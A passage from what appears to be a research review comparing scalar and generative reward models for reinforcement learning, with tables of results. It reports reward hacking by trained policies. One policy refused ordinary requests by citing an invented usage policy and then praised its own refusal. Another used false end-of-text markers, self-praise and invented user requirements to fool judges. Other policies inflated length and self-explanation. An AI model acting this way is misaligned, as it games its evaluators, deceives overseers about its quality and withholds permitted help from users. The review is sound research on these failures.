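| Raw score | 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Probability of beating the reference | 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 | −1.60, −0.06, 0.68, 0.98 |
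| Win or loss | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The update still favours the longest reply when the reward is the raw score or the probability. Once every reply beats the reference, the binary reward stops favouring longer replies, but it also stops favouring better ones, because all replies get the same reward. A binary reward is thus more stable partly because it stops training the policy on prompts where its replies already beat the reference.

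The second reward model may also have kept replies short. It was trained to tell human messages from machine-written ones, and very long replies would probably have looked machine-written. The researchers report no WorldPM run with this extra reward, so its effect is unknown.

The training data also had a length bias, because the researchers had kept only high-scoring replies as the preferred ones, and these were typically longer than the rejected ones. When they checked by hand, they found that longer replies were often better, but WorldPM had learned to give longer replies higher scores regardless of content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains how this can happen. A preference label records which response won but not why, so a Bradley-Terry model can learn to reward any feature that the winners tend to share.

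Empathy GenRM learned from the same preference pairs without developing such an extreme preference for longer replies, which is some evidence in its favour. However, it also trained on written reasoning from which the researchers had removed flawed arguments, and this may have discouraged it from judging by length. WorldPM's 98.0% accuracy may be partly due to the length bias, if preferred replies were also longer in the test set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scalar models like WorldPM are unstable to train and easy to exploit. Their result shows this for one scalar model and one biased dataset, and a scalar model trained on pairs of similar length might have done better.

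### Exploited judges in the same project

The Echo-N1 policy also exploited generative judges. The researchers wanted replies that sounded human as well as empathetic, and they first used leading commercial language models to judge how human the replies sounded. The reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange text that the judge scored highly. The researchers collected these outputs as a test set of hard examples and trained two judges of their own, one given only the reply and one also given the conversation.

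| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that saw only the reply did best on both tests, but in reinforcement learning it led to severe reward hacking. The policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. Of the two, only the judge that also saw the conversation was usable, although it missed most of the hard examples. Those examples recorded how the policy had fooled earlier judges, so they could not show whether a new judge had a different weakness, such as being unable to tell when a reply didn't answer the user.

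The judge that was given the conversation could still ignore it and evaluate replies by style alone. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the last user message in some training examples with one from another dialogue.

Reinforcement learning could also exploit the reward used to train the empathy judge. When the researchers rewarded the judge only for reaching the right verdict, its reward quickly levelled off and its accuracy on held-out examples declined. Multiplying that reward by a score for the quality of its reasoning kept accuracy improving.

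### Creative writing

In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba found a similar reversal between static accuracy and training results. They trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge for Chinese creative writing. The judge reads two texts, writes principles for the task and a critique, and scores each text from 0 to 10.

| Test of the reward model | Scalar model | Generative judge |
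|---|---|---|
| Cultural and creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Everyday writing, such as messages and posts | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| RewardBench | 92.9% | 87.4% |
| Chinese part of a multilingual RewardBench | 89.4% | 86.1% |

The scalar model learned from all of the company's roughly 200,000 preference pairs, while the judge learned from only about 10,000 writing pairs. The researchers stopped training the judge early because they were discarding over 95% of the prompts for giving no learning signal and each step had become too slow. The judge's accuracy had not clearly levelled off, so these figures probably understate what the method can achieve.

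Both policies started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction training. The researchers evaluated them with WritingBench, a public benchmark scored by a language model, and with their own test of 211 requests.

| Policy | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained on the scalar model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained on the generative judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |

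A different policy scores higher on each of the two tests. Jia and colleagues treat the WritingBench score of 8.87 as inflated, because the policy trained with the scalar reward model began producing largely unreadable gibberish early in training. If they are right, the language model that scores WritingBench overrated the policy's responses, as the scalar reward model did.

The scores on the in-house test come from a scalar reward model. The researchers trained it on human judgements of earlier responses to the same 211 requests, and they report that it agrees well with human raters. Neither policy trained against this model, so although the test favours the generative judge, it also shows that a scalar model can be useful as an outside check.

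Length is more direct evidence of hacking. The researchers also measured how much of each response explained how well the text met the request, because reward models can score responses with such explanations higher.

| Policy | Average length | Length of added self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the scalar model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained on the generative judge | 1,292 | 58 |

Self-explanation made up 22% of the first policy's output and about 4% of the second's. The first policy's stories were 580 units longer on average, and self-explanation accounts for 359 of those units. Without it, they were still 18% longer, though this doesn't necessarily make them worse.

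The gap was much smaller when both policies started from a model that had already been fine-tuned for writing.

| Policy | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Further trained on the scalar model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Further trained on the generative judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

On the in-house test, the generative judge's lead fell from 1.01 to 0.24 points. One possible reason is that a fine-tuned model rarely writes gibberish, so training has less chance to reinforce it. Human raters also compared the last two policies on 166 requests, and the one trained on the generative judge won 28, tied 120 and lost 18. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 46 decided comparisons would occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a difference. The same policy beat the fine-tuned model it started from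 more clearly, with 47 wins, 106 ties and 13 losses.

The runs differed in training algorithm as well as reward model. The scalar runs used GRPO, while the generative runs used a new method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). BRPO picks one response at random from each group and has the judge compare the others with it. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise, with no division by the standard deviation. BRPO also drops prompts whose verdicts are too one-sided, which in a group of 16 means at least 13 verdicts agree.

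BRPO wouldn't remove a consistent preference for long or self-praising text. If the judge had one, the longer responses in each group would still win more often, and each win would count fully however close the comparison was. The fact that the self-explanations were short therefore suggests that the judge overrated self-explanations less than the scalar model did. It is unclear whether this is due to the written critique, the comparison of two texts or the selected training data, because Jia and colleagues did not train a policy using BRPO with the scalar model.

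Later work has cited these results as a reason to use pairwise generative judges. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, write that comparing responses reduces hacking such as excessive length, but they didn't train a policy on a scalar model to test this. They also added a length penalty of up to 5 points because they had seen policies write too much on short tasks and too little on long ones. The judge's verdict was worth only 2 points either way, so their runs can't show that a pairwise judge controls length on its own.

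### Verifiers, known solutions and reference answers

A larger study from ByteDance suggests that a generative model's resistance to reward hacking depends on what it compares the response with. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS), Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train policies with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. The reward came from three sources. Verifier programs checked tasks such as coding, for example by running the code. For other reasoning tasks, a pairwise generative model compared the policy's response with a known solution. For tasks such as creative writing, the same kind of model compared it with the best of several responses from an earlier version of the policy, as chosen by a Bradley-Terry model.

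| Source of reward | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|
| Verifiers | throughout training |
| Generative model with a known solution | until about step 2,800 |
| Bradley-Terry model, or generative model with a chosen reference response | until about step 2,100, then declined |

Shen and colleagues rank verifiers as most resistant to hacking, then the generative model with known solutions, then the generative model without them. The paper gives one figure for both the scalar model and the generative model without known solutions, so it reports no advantage from generated output alone. Having a known solution seems to matter more. Without one, the generative model also inherits some of the scalar model's mistakes, because it uses responses picked by the scalar model as its standard.

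The ranking is also confounded because each source of reward scored different tasks. Creative writing lacks the clear answers of code and mathematics, so its test scores might have peaked earlier under any reward model. The study did not check this by applying all the reward types to the same tasks.

The researchers also found hacking when they manually inspected high-scoring responses. Their generative reward model gives scores from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the response is as good as its reference. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of five million newly collected prompts, so it appeared to beat references that were supposed to be close to the best available. Many high-scoring responses were worse than their references and contained patterns that raised the score. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

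A reference answer alone does not prevent reward hacking. In Echo-N1 it delayed hacking by about 1,000 samples, and at ByteDance the policy learned to beat the reference without writing better responses.

Shen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how finely each reward distinguishes responses. They sampled five responses to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance among them, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The generative model without known solutions gave clearly different scores only when the texts differed a lot. Verifiers and the generative model with known solutions also separated texts that differed only a little. With a reward model that responds mostly to large differences, the policy may learn broad changes in style before it learns to get details right. However, edit distance is a crude measure because it counts a changed digit the same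 way in a story as in a calculation, where the change matters more.

Policy entropy fell continuously in ByteDance's initial run, whereas it rose and then fell in both Echo-N1 runs. The researchers got better results by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores. With this selection, test scores kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while those of the ordinary run levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% instead made results worse. When the researchers combined the selection with early training on mathematics and code, entropy stayed higher on creative writing and role-play but fell further on reasoning tasks.

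### Image and video generation

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, is one of the closest tests of output type. It compares reward models for image generation built from vision-language models, which read both images and text. The regressive version has a numerical head. The pointwise generative version uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether an image is good. In the pairwise version, the model is asked whether the image is better than a reference image. Human evaluators then checked how well the trained image generators followed their prompts.

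| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Numerical head, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes", with a reference image | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Changing the reward model's output from a number to a token probability added 0.8 points for one generator and 0.3 for the other. Adding a reference image added another 1.4 and 0.6 points. Training with the numerical head had already produced most of the improvement over the untrained generators.

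Even the comparison between the two single-image versions isn't perfectly controlled. The generative version received extra instructions about what makes a good image, and its training added a small penalty for classifying single images wrongly. But it used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the two versions' training objectives differed less than those in the text studies.

Other changes had larger effects. For Seedream-3.0, training the reward model on written explanations raised the result from 81.6 to 83.6. In that setup, the reward model gives its verdict before its explanation, so the gain must come from training on the explanations rather than from reasoning before the verdict. Increasing the reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters raised the result from 74.9 to 84.8.

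Static accuracy again predicted training results imperfectly. The 4-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one on held-out training data (65.4% against 69.4%), but Seedream-3.0 scored 79.5 when trained with the larger model and 75.3 with the smaller. Accuracy on public data from other sources better predicted how the reward models ranked, although the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models were almost tied at 71.9% and Seedream-3.0's scores with them differed by 2.1 points.

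Wu and colleagues also claim that the generative model resists reward hacking better, because at 2 billion parameters its rewards varied more during training than the numerical head's. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed to similar, high-scoring images. But rewards can also become similar because all the images are good, and variance depends on the scale of the scores. A probability can't have a variance above 0.25, while a numerical head has no such limit. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance is another reason for caution, since high variance can speed up the exploitation of errors. The human ratings are better evidence, and they show a small benefit.

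The result is also limited evidence about language models, because the training methods differ. RewardDance passes the reward's gradient through the reward model into the image generator, while language-model training with GRPO samples whole responses and uses only their scores. The two methods could therefore expose different weaknesses in the same reward model.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a study of video reward models, suggests that the output type may matter less than the training loss. It used the same kind of vision-language model to compare a numerical head with the score for a "yes" token. For judging physical realism and deformed bodies, accuracy on familiar data was 74.7% with the head and 75.4% with the token. On videos from other generators, it was 78.7% with the head and 78.5% with the token. When the models judged whether videos matched their prompts, the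 scores of both types collapsed to a few distinct values. The study did not use either version to train a video generator.

They did so with two versions of a scalar model, each trained with a different loss. The first learned only from pairs of one good and one bad video. The second also learned from pairs of equally good videos, which it had to score alike. This requirement discourages the model from giving very high scores to a few good videos that share some irrelevant feature.

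| Training of the scalar model | Accuracy | Human fidelity after training | Motion quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a winner | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Pairs with a winner and ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Accuracy barely changed, but the video generator trained on the second version did much better on both outside measures. Lian and colleagues also tried a penalty for misclassifying single videos, similar to the one in RewardDance's single-image generative model. Accuracy stayed about the same, but motion quality fell to 0.115. The result of comparing one scalar model with one generative model could therefore depend on the loss chosen for either one.

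### Closer matches in text

Among language-model studies, the one by Wang and colleagues comes closest to changing only the reward model's output type, since both of its reward models use the same 3-billion-parameter Llama base and the same preference labels. The generative model ranked responses much more accurately, but when the researchers used its token probabilities as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy improved only marginally more than with the scalar model. They attribute the small difference to a mismatch between learning to compare responses and having to give each one a useful score.

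In Echo-N1 and *Writing-Zero*, by contrast, the scalar model was more accurate but gave worse results in training. Static accuracy didn't predict the size of the benefit in any of the three studies, and in two of them it didn't predict which model would do better. Wang and colleagues used probabilities as rewards, while the other two studies used binary verdicts, which may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' generative model also learned to compare responses instead of scoring each one separately, so even this study doesn't isolate the effect of producing text.

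*SHE* (2025) found a similarly small gap on a task with more clearly defined answers. It trained a model to judge whether products match a shopper's search, and tested it on 13,000 examples. The system's macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall across categories, was 77.31 with a scalar reward model added and 77.66 with a generative one. This 0.35-point gap is smaller than the standard error of an ordinary accuracy of 77% on that many examples, which is about 0.4 points. The generative model's written reasons were easier to inspect, which may be useful even if the scores are equal.

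Generative reward models can be useful in training without comparing pairs of responses. In *CE-RM* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge scored one response at a time while GRPO trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 50,000 prompts. The policy improved steadily on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and did better than policies trained with the baseline reward models. Language models judge the responses on Arena Hard, so the result could partly reflect preferences they share with the reward model.

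### What each study varied

The table lists what changed along with the output type in each comparison of scalar and generative models.

| Study | Also changed | Kept the same | Result with the generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Echo-N1) | model size, reasoning, reference answer, binary reward, second reward model | preference pairs, policy | no runaway length |
| Jia and colleagues | training data, reasoning, pairwise comparison, binary reward, algorithm | starting policy | less self-explanation, higher in-house score, slight lead with human raters |
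| Shen and colleagues | tasks, known solutions | PPO | later peak only with known solutions |
| Wu and colleagues, one image | instructions, small extra loss | reward model size, image generator | 0.3 to 0.8 points higher |
| Wu and colleagues, with reference | the above, and a reference image | reward model size, image generator | 0.9 to 2.2 points higher |
| Lian and colleagues | nothing else reported | type of vision-language model | almost equal accuracy, no policy trained |
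| Wang and colleagues | pairwise comparison | base model, preference labels | marginally better policy |
| *SHE* | not specified | training pipeline | 0.35 points higher |

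## Experiments that vary the generative judge

Two studies from 2026 compared generative judges with one another instead of with scalar models. In each, researchers trained some small Qwen3 judges to reason in writing and others to answer directly. They then trained policies with these judges and used a larger language model as the gold scorer. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored higher than those trained with the direct judges in one study and usually lower in the other.

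### Policies that fooled the gold scorer

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold scorer. Its weights are open, so researchers can read its written reasoning and train other models on it. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained judges on about 164,000 of these scores. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so they came from a different model family than the gold scorer.

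The answer-only judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges took more compute to train and run, so they had at most 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the gold scorer's reasoning as well as its scores, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for accurate scores. This second stage mainly fixed malformed judgements, such as endless repetition, which made up 5% to 10% of the output after distillation.

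The researchers then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, running GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score. At intervals, the gold scorer rated the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With answer-only judges, most policies eventually earned a perfect 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and led to higher peak gold scores, but every policy was hacking by the end, even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty to runs with that judge didn't help at any of the four strengths tried, which matches what Gao and colleagues found for scalar models.

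With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies also earned nearly the highest possible reward, but this time their gold scores rose too, so training appeared successful by the gold scorer's measure. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused ordinary requests. It cited an invented usage policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for, marked the response as finished, and then added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The researchers found this pattern consistently across the 100 or so examples they inspected. In the example they published, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented usage policy as real, judged the refusal correct on that basis, and gave it a 9.

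The judges' instructions already warned against responses crafted to earn a high score, because similar outputs had appeared in preliminary runs. The researchers rewrote the gold scorer's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the scorer still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found similar transfer in mathematics, where wrong answers that fooled one judge also fooled judges from other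 model families.

The gold score therefore can't show which kind of judge trained the more useful policy. A policy trained with an answer-only judge scores low when gpt-oss-120b detects its failure, but one trained with a reasoning judge can score high despite a failure that gpt-oss-120b misses. The only human evaluation was the researchers' own inspection of the responses.

### What the reasoning judges needed

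Liu and colleagues changed the judges in several ways to find out what produced the high gold scores. The table shows agreement with the gold scorer as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | low |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | high |
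| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | high |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.1 | low |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 86.0 | low |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | mixed |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | low |

A judge's static agreement does not predict its result in the last column of the table. Policies exploited the answer-only judge with the highest agreement, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to high gold scores despite having lower agreement than either answer-only judge in the table.

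Distillation affected reward hacking the most, though it changed agreement the least. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge lost less than one point of agreement, but policies trained against it hacked it in much the same way as other policies hacked answer-only judges. Judges trained without distillation still reasoned before scoring, but they had learned only from whether their scores were right, so written reasoning alone was not enough to prevent hacking.

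The rubrics were lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt. They raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9 and helped the trained one slightly, but did not prevent reward hacking. Giving an answer-only judge the gold scorer's criteria did not work as well as training a judge on the gold scorer's reasoning.

To vary reasoning effort, the researchers distilled judges from gpt-oss-120b at its low, medium and high settings. They kept only examples that the lower settings scored the same as the high one, so the labels were equally good. The resulting judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning on average. Policies earned high rewards from the low-effort judge sooner and then hacked it more severely. The medium-effort judge gave better results, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average they were not as good as the high-effort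 judge's.

Small or untrained reasoning judges also did worse. Gold scores under a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked higher and fell less than under an answer-only judge of the same size, but they still fell. Policies trained with an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge quickly earned higher rewards from it, but their gold scores showed only limited improvement.

The same pattern appeared when judges compared two responses instead of scoring one. Policies trained with the answer-only judge learned to hack it, while those trained with the reasoning judge did well with the gold scorer. The Llama policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. These figures are corrected for style; without the correction, the policy scored above 97% on both sets.

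This policy had also learned to deceive by inserting false end-of-text markers, repeatedly praising its own answers, and restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's and marked down the competing response for missing them. This last tactic is especially suited to comparisons because it can hurt the competing response as well as help the policy's own.

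### The cost of judging

Reasoning judges can use as much computing power as the policy they train. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge. A full run took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours. At high effort, the judge generated about 7,900 tokens of reasoning to score a group of eight responses, compared with 350 at low effort. Policies exploited the judge most severely at low effort.

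Pairwise judging takes even more compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues set each response's reward to its win rate against the others in its group. Training took about six times as long as with single scores on the same hardware. At that rate, a 1,200-step run would take about 46,000 GPU-hours, so they did not repeat the experiment at a larger scale.

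Several groups have reduced the number of comparisons. *IRPM* (2026) describes two existing approaches. A knockout tournament needs roughly $n \log n$ comparisons for $n$ responses, while comparing every response with one sampled response needs about $n$. Jia and colleagues used the second approach for creative writing. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) instead places the responses in a ring and compares only neighbours. Each response then appears once in first position and once in second, so a judge's preference for either position cancels out.

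| Method | Judge calls for 8 responses | Judge calls for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 8 | 16 |
| Compare every pair once | 28 | 120 |
| Compare neighbours in a ring | 8 | 16 |
| Compare with one sampled response | 7 | 15 |

With fewer comparisons, each reward depends more on chance. In a ring of 16 responses, each one is compared with only two of the 15 others, so a mediocre response between two bad ones can win both comparisons.

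More comparisons do not necessarily give a better policy. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compared judging every pair of responses with running a tournament that ranks responses in small groups over several rounds. The tournament cut judge calls per prompt from 28 to 21 and training time from 88.6 to 67.8 hours, and the policy trained with it scored 6 points higher. If every call took equally long, these figures imply that judging took about 94% of the training time in the all-pairs run.

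### Judges of short stories

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in creative writing. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold scorer more often than their answer-only judges did at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak quality, as measured by the gold scorer, in seven of eight matched settings.

The researchers measured quality with Elo ratings calculated from the gold scorer's comparisons of stories from different points in training. A difference of 100 points means the higher-rated policy should win about 64% of comparisons. In the table, a positive number favours the answer-only judge. The last column averages each run's five best snapshots, so one lucky snapshot matters less.

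| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo (95% interval) | Gap in best five (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
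| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

The average gap in peak rating was 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, and a second run could have given a different result. Ratings also fluctuated during training. In a related experiment, one policy's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps, about as much as the average gap.

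Policies trained with answer-only judges also declined less after their peak. The average run lost 60 points between its peak and the end of training with an answer-only judge, and 130 with a reasoning judge. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the judge's own rating of the policy kept rising.

Training a reasoning judge for longer may make it more accurate but a worse source of reward. Raychev and colleagues saved one judge every 50 steps as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. Rewards from the step-250 version, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than rewards from the final version. This comparison used only one judge and a shorter policy run than the main experiments, so it doesn't show at what accuracy training should stop.

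Making the judge larger helped even when it was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the answer-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Size had a less consistent effect for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451). In a model fitted across all the settings, each doubling of judge size is associated with a gain of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, but the model has six coefficients and was fitted to only 16 results. Wang (2026) also found, in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, that policies trained on school mathematics problems exploited larger judges less deeply within a model family.

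Larger policies reached their peak sooner with a reasoning judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. Gao and colleagues did not see this effect with scalar reward models. Larger policies may find a reasoning judge's weaknesses faster, or they may simply learn everything faster, including how to write better stories.

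Weakening the KL constraint did not hurt the gold ratings over the period studied. With an answer-only judge, lowering DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 378 to 1,122. These policies may not have trained long enough for quality to decline.

### Doubts about the story ratings

Stories earned high gold ratings even when they were very similar to one another. At the peak of the run in which a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge trained a policy of the same size, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line. They also repeated lines more often than stories from the run with the matching reasoning judge. Neither the judge nor the gold scorer could penalise this similarity directly, because each comparison shows two stories written for a single prompt.

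Raychev and colleagues also had another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare the two policies' stories in two of the settings, using 40 prompts in each. It chose the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval of 42% to 63%. As they note, this result is inconclusive.

This suggests that the gold scorer's large Elo gaps depend on its own preferences. The gaps predict how often a judge with the same preferences would choose the answer-only judge's policy.

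| Judge size | Win rate predicted from gold Elo | Win rate with the 235B judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 42.5% (28.5% to 57.8%) |
| 14B | 82% | 62.5% (47.0% to 75.8%) |

Both predictions lie above the corresponding intervals. Some difference is expected because Elo ratings predict individual match-ups only approximately and the second judge had different instructions. But the second judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, and if the advantage is small even under such a similar judge, people might not notice any advantage.

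### Why the rankings might differ

The two studies may disagree because their gold scorers worked differently. Liu and colleagues used a gold scorer that reasoned at length, and reasoning judges led to higher scores. Raychev and colleagues used one that answered directly, and the judges that usually did better also answered directly. A judge that works like the gold scorer may make the same errors, and exploiting those errors raises both scores. This explanation is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither tested it.

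Sharing the gold scorer's format isn't enough for a judge to produce policies with high gold scores. Liu and colleagues' judges without distillation reasoned before scoring, as the gold scorer does, but their policies still ended with low gold scores. The results fit better if the judge must have learned to judge as the gold scorer does. The results for the low-effort judges, which copied shorter reasoning than the gold scorer used, and for the answer-only judges with rubrics are consistent with this too.

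Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges closely resembled their gold scorer. They belonged to the same model family, were trained by the same supervised method and learned from the gold scorer's verdicts. The researchers raise the possibility that, on unfamiliar stories, the trained judges and the gold scorer might both rely on preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models, and so agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

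Another possible explanation is that reasoning works badly when the judge learns only from whether its verdict was right. Both groups trained reasoning judges this way, and these judges were usually poor sources of reward. A judge can reach the right verdict on familiar examples through bad arguments, and those arguments may fail on the new responses that a policy writes. This would explain the reasoning judges' results in both studies without relying on their similarity to the gold scorer.

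Answer-only judges did well in Raychev and colleagues' study but failed in the other. Similarity to the gold scorer could explain this, but so could other differences between the studies. Raychev and colleagues studied only stories, discarded pairs when the judge's preference changed with the order of the pair, and stopped most runs after about 460 steps, so their answer-only policies might have collapsed later. Pairwise judging is a less likely reason, because policies also hacked Liu and colleagues' pairwise answer-only judge.

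Two other studies support the idea that the quality of the judge's reasoning matters. Lai, Huang and colleagues (*R-Align*, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two off-the-shelf reasoning judges. The judges had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks, and rewards rose steadily with both. With one judge, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but with the other, its average score collapsed.

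| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Right verdict, wrong reason: Qwen3-14B | Right verdict, wrong reason: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The policy that collapsed was trained with RRM-32B as its judge. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts whose reasoning missed the decisive point. For example, a judge might correctly choose a comforting reply, but for its bullet points instead of its empathy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for two of the benchmarks and combined human reviewers' comments to produce those for HelpSteer3. It then checked the judges' reasoning against the reference reasons for all three benchmarks.

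Training a 14-billion-parameter judge only on verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if both its verdict and its reasoning were right, that share fell to 29.2%. The judges they trained this way also produced better policies.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using reasons written by human experts. When they trained their judge on verdicts alone, it recovered fewer of the experts' reasons. Also rewarding the judge for matching those reasons raised the share it recovered from 25% to 37%, and the policy trained with this judge did 7% better on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts. That gain is weak evidence of better writing, since Liu and colleagues' policy scored 89.6%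 on the same kind of prompts by producing refusals.

These results show that a reasoning judge's arguments affect the policy it trains, but they don't settle whether similarity to the gold scorer caused the opposite rankings. An experiment could test this by training both kinds of judge on labels from both kinds of gold scorer and asking people to rate the resulting policies.

### Rubrics with weak and strong verifiers

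A rubric gives each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, such as naming three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor, and a language model called the verifier decides whether the response meets each one. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first and third earns a reward of 0.7.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions, changing only the verifier between runs. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results using the same rubrics.

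The exploitation rate covers only criteria that the policy has just begun to satisfy, according to the verifier. It is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. It excludes errors that the verifier already made before training, so it tracks what the policy is learning.

| Run | Verifier's agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
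|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

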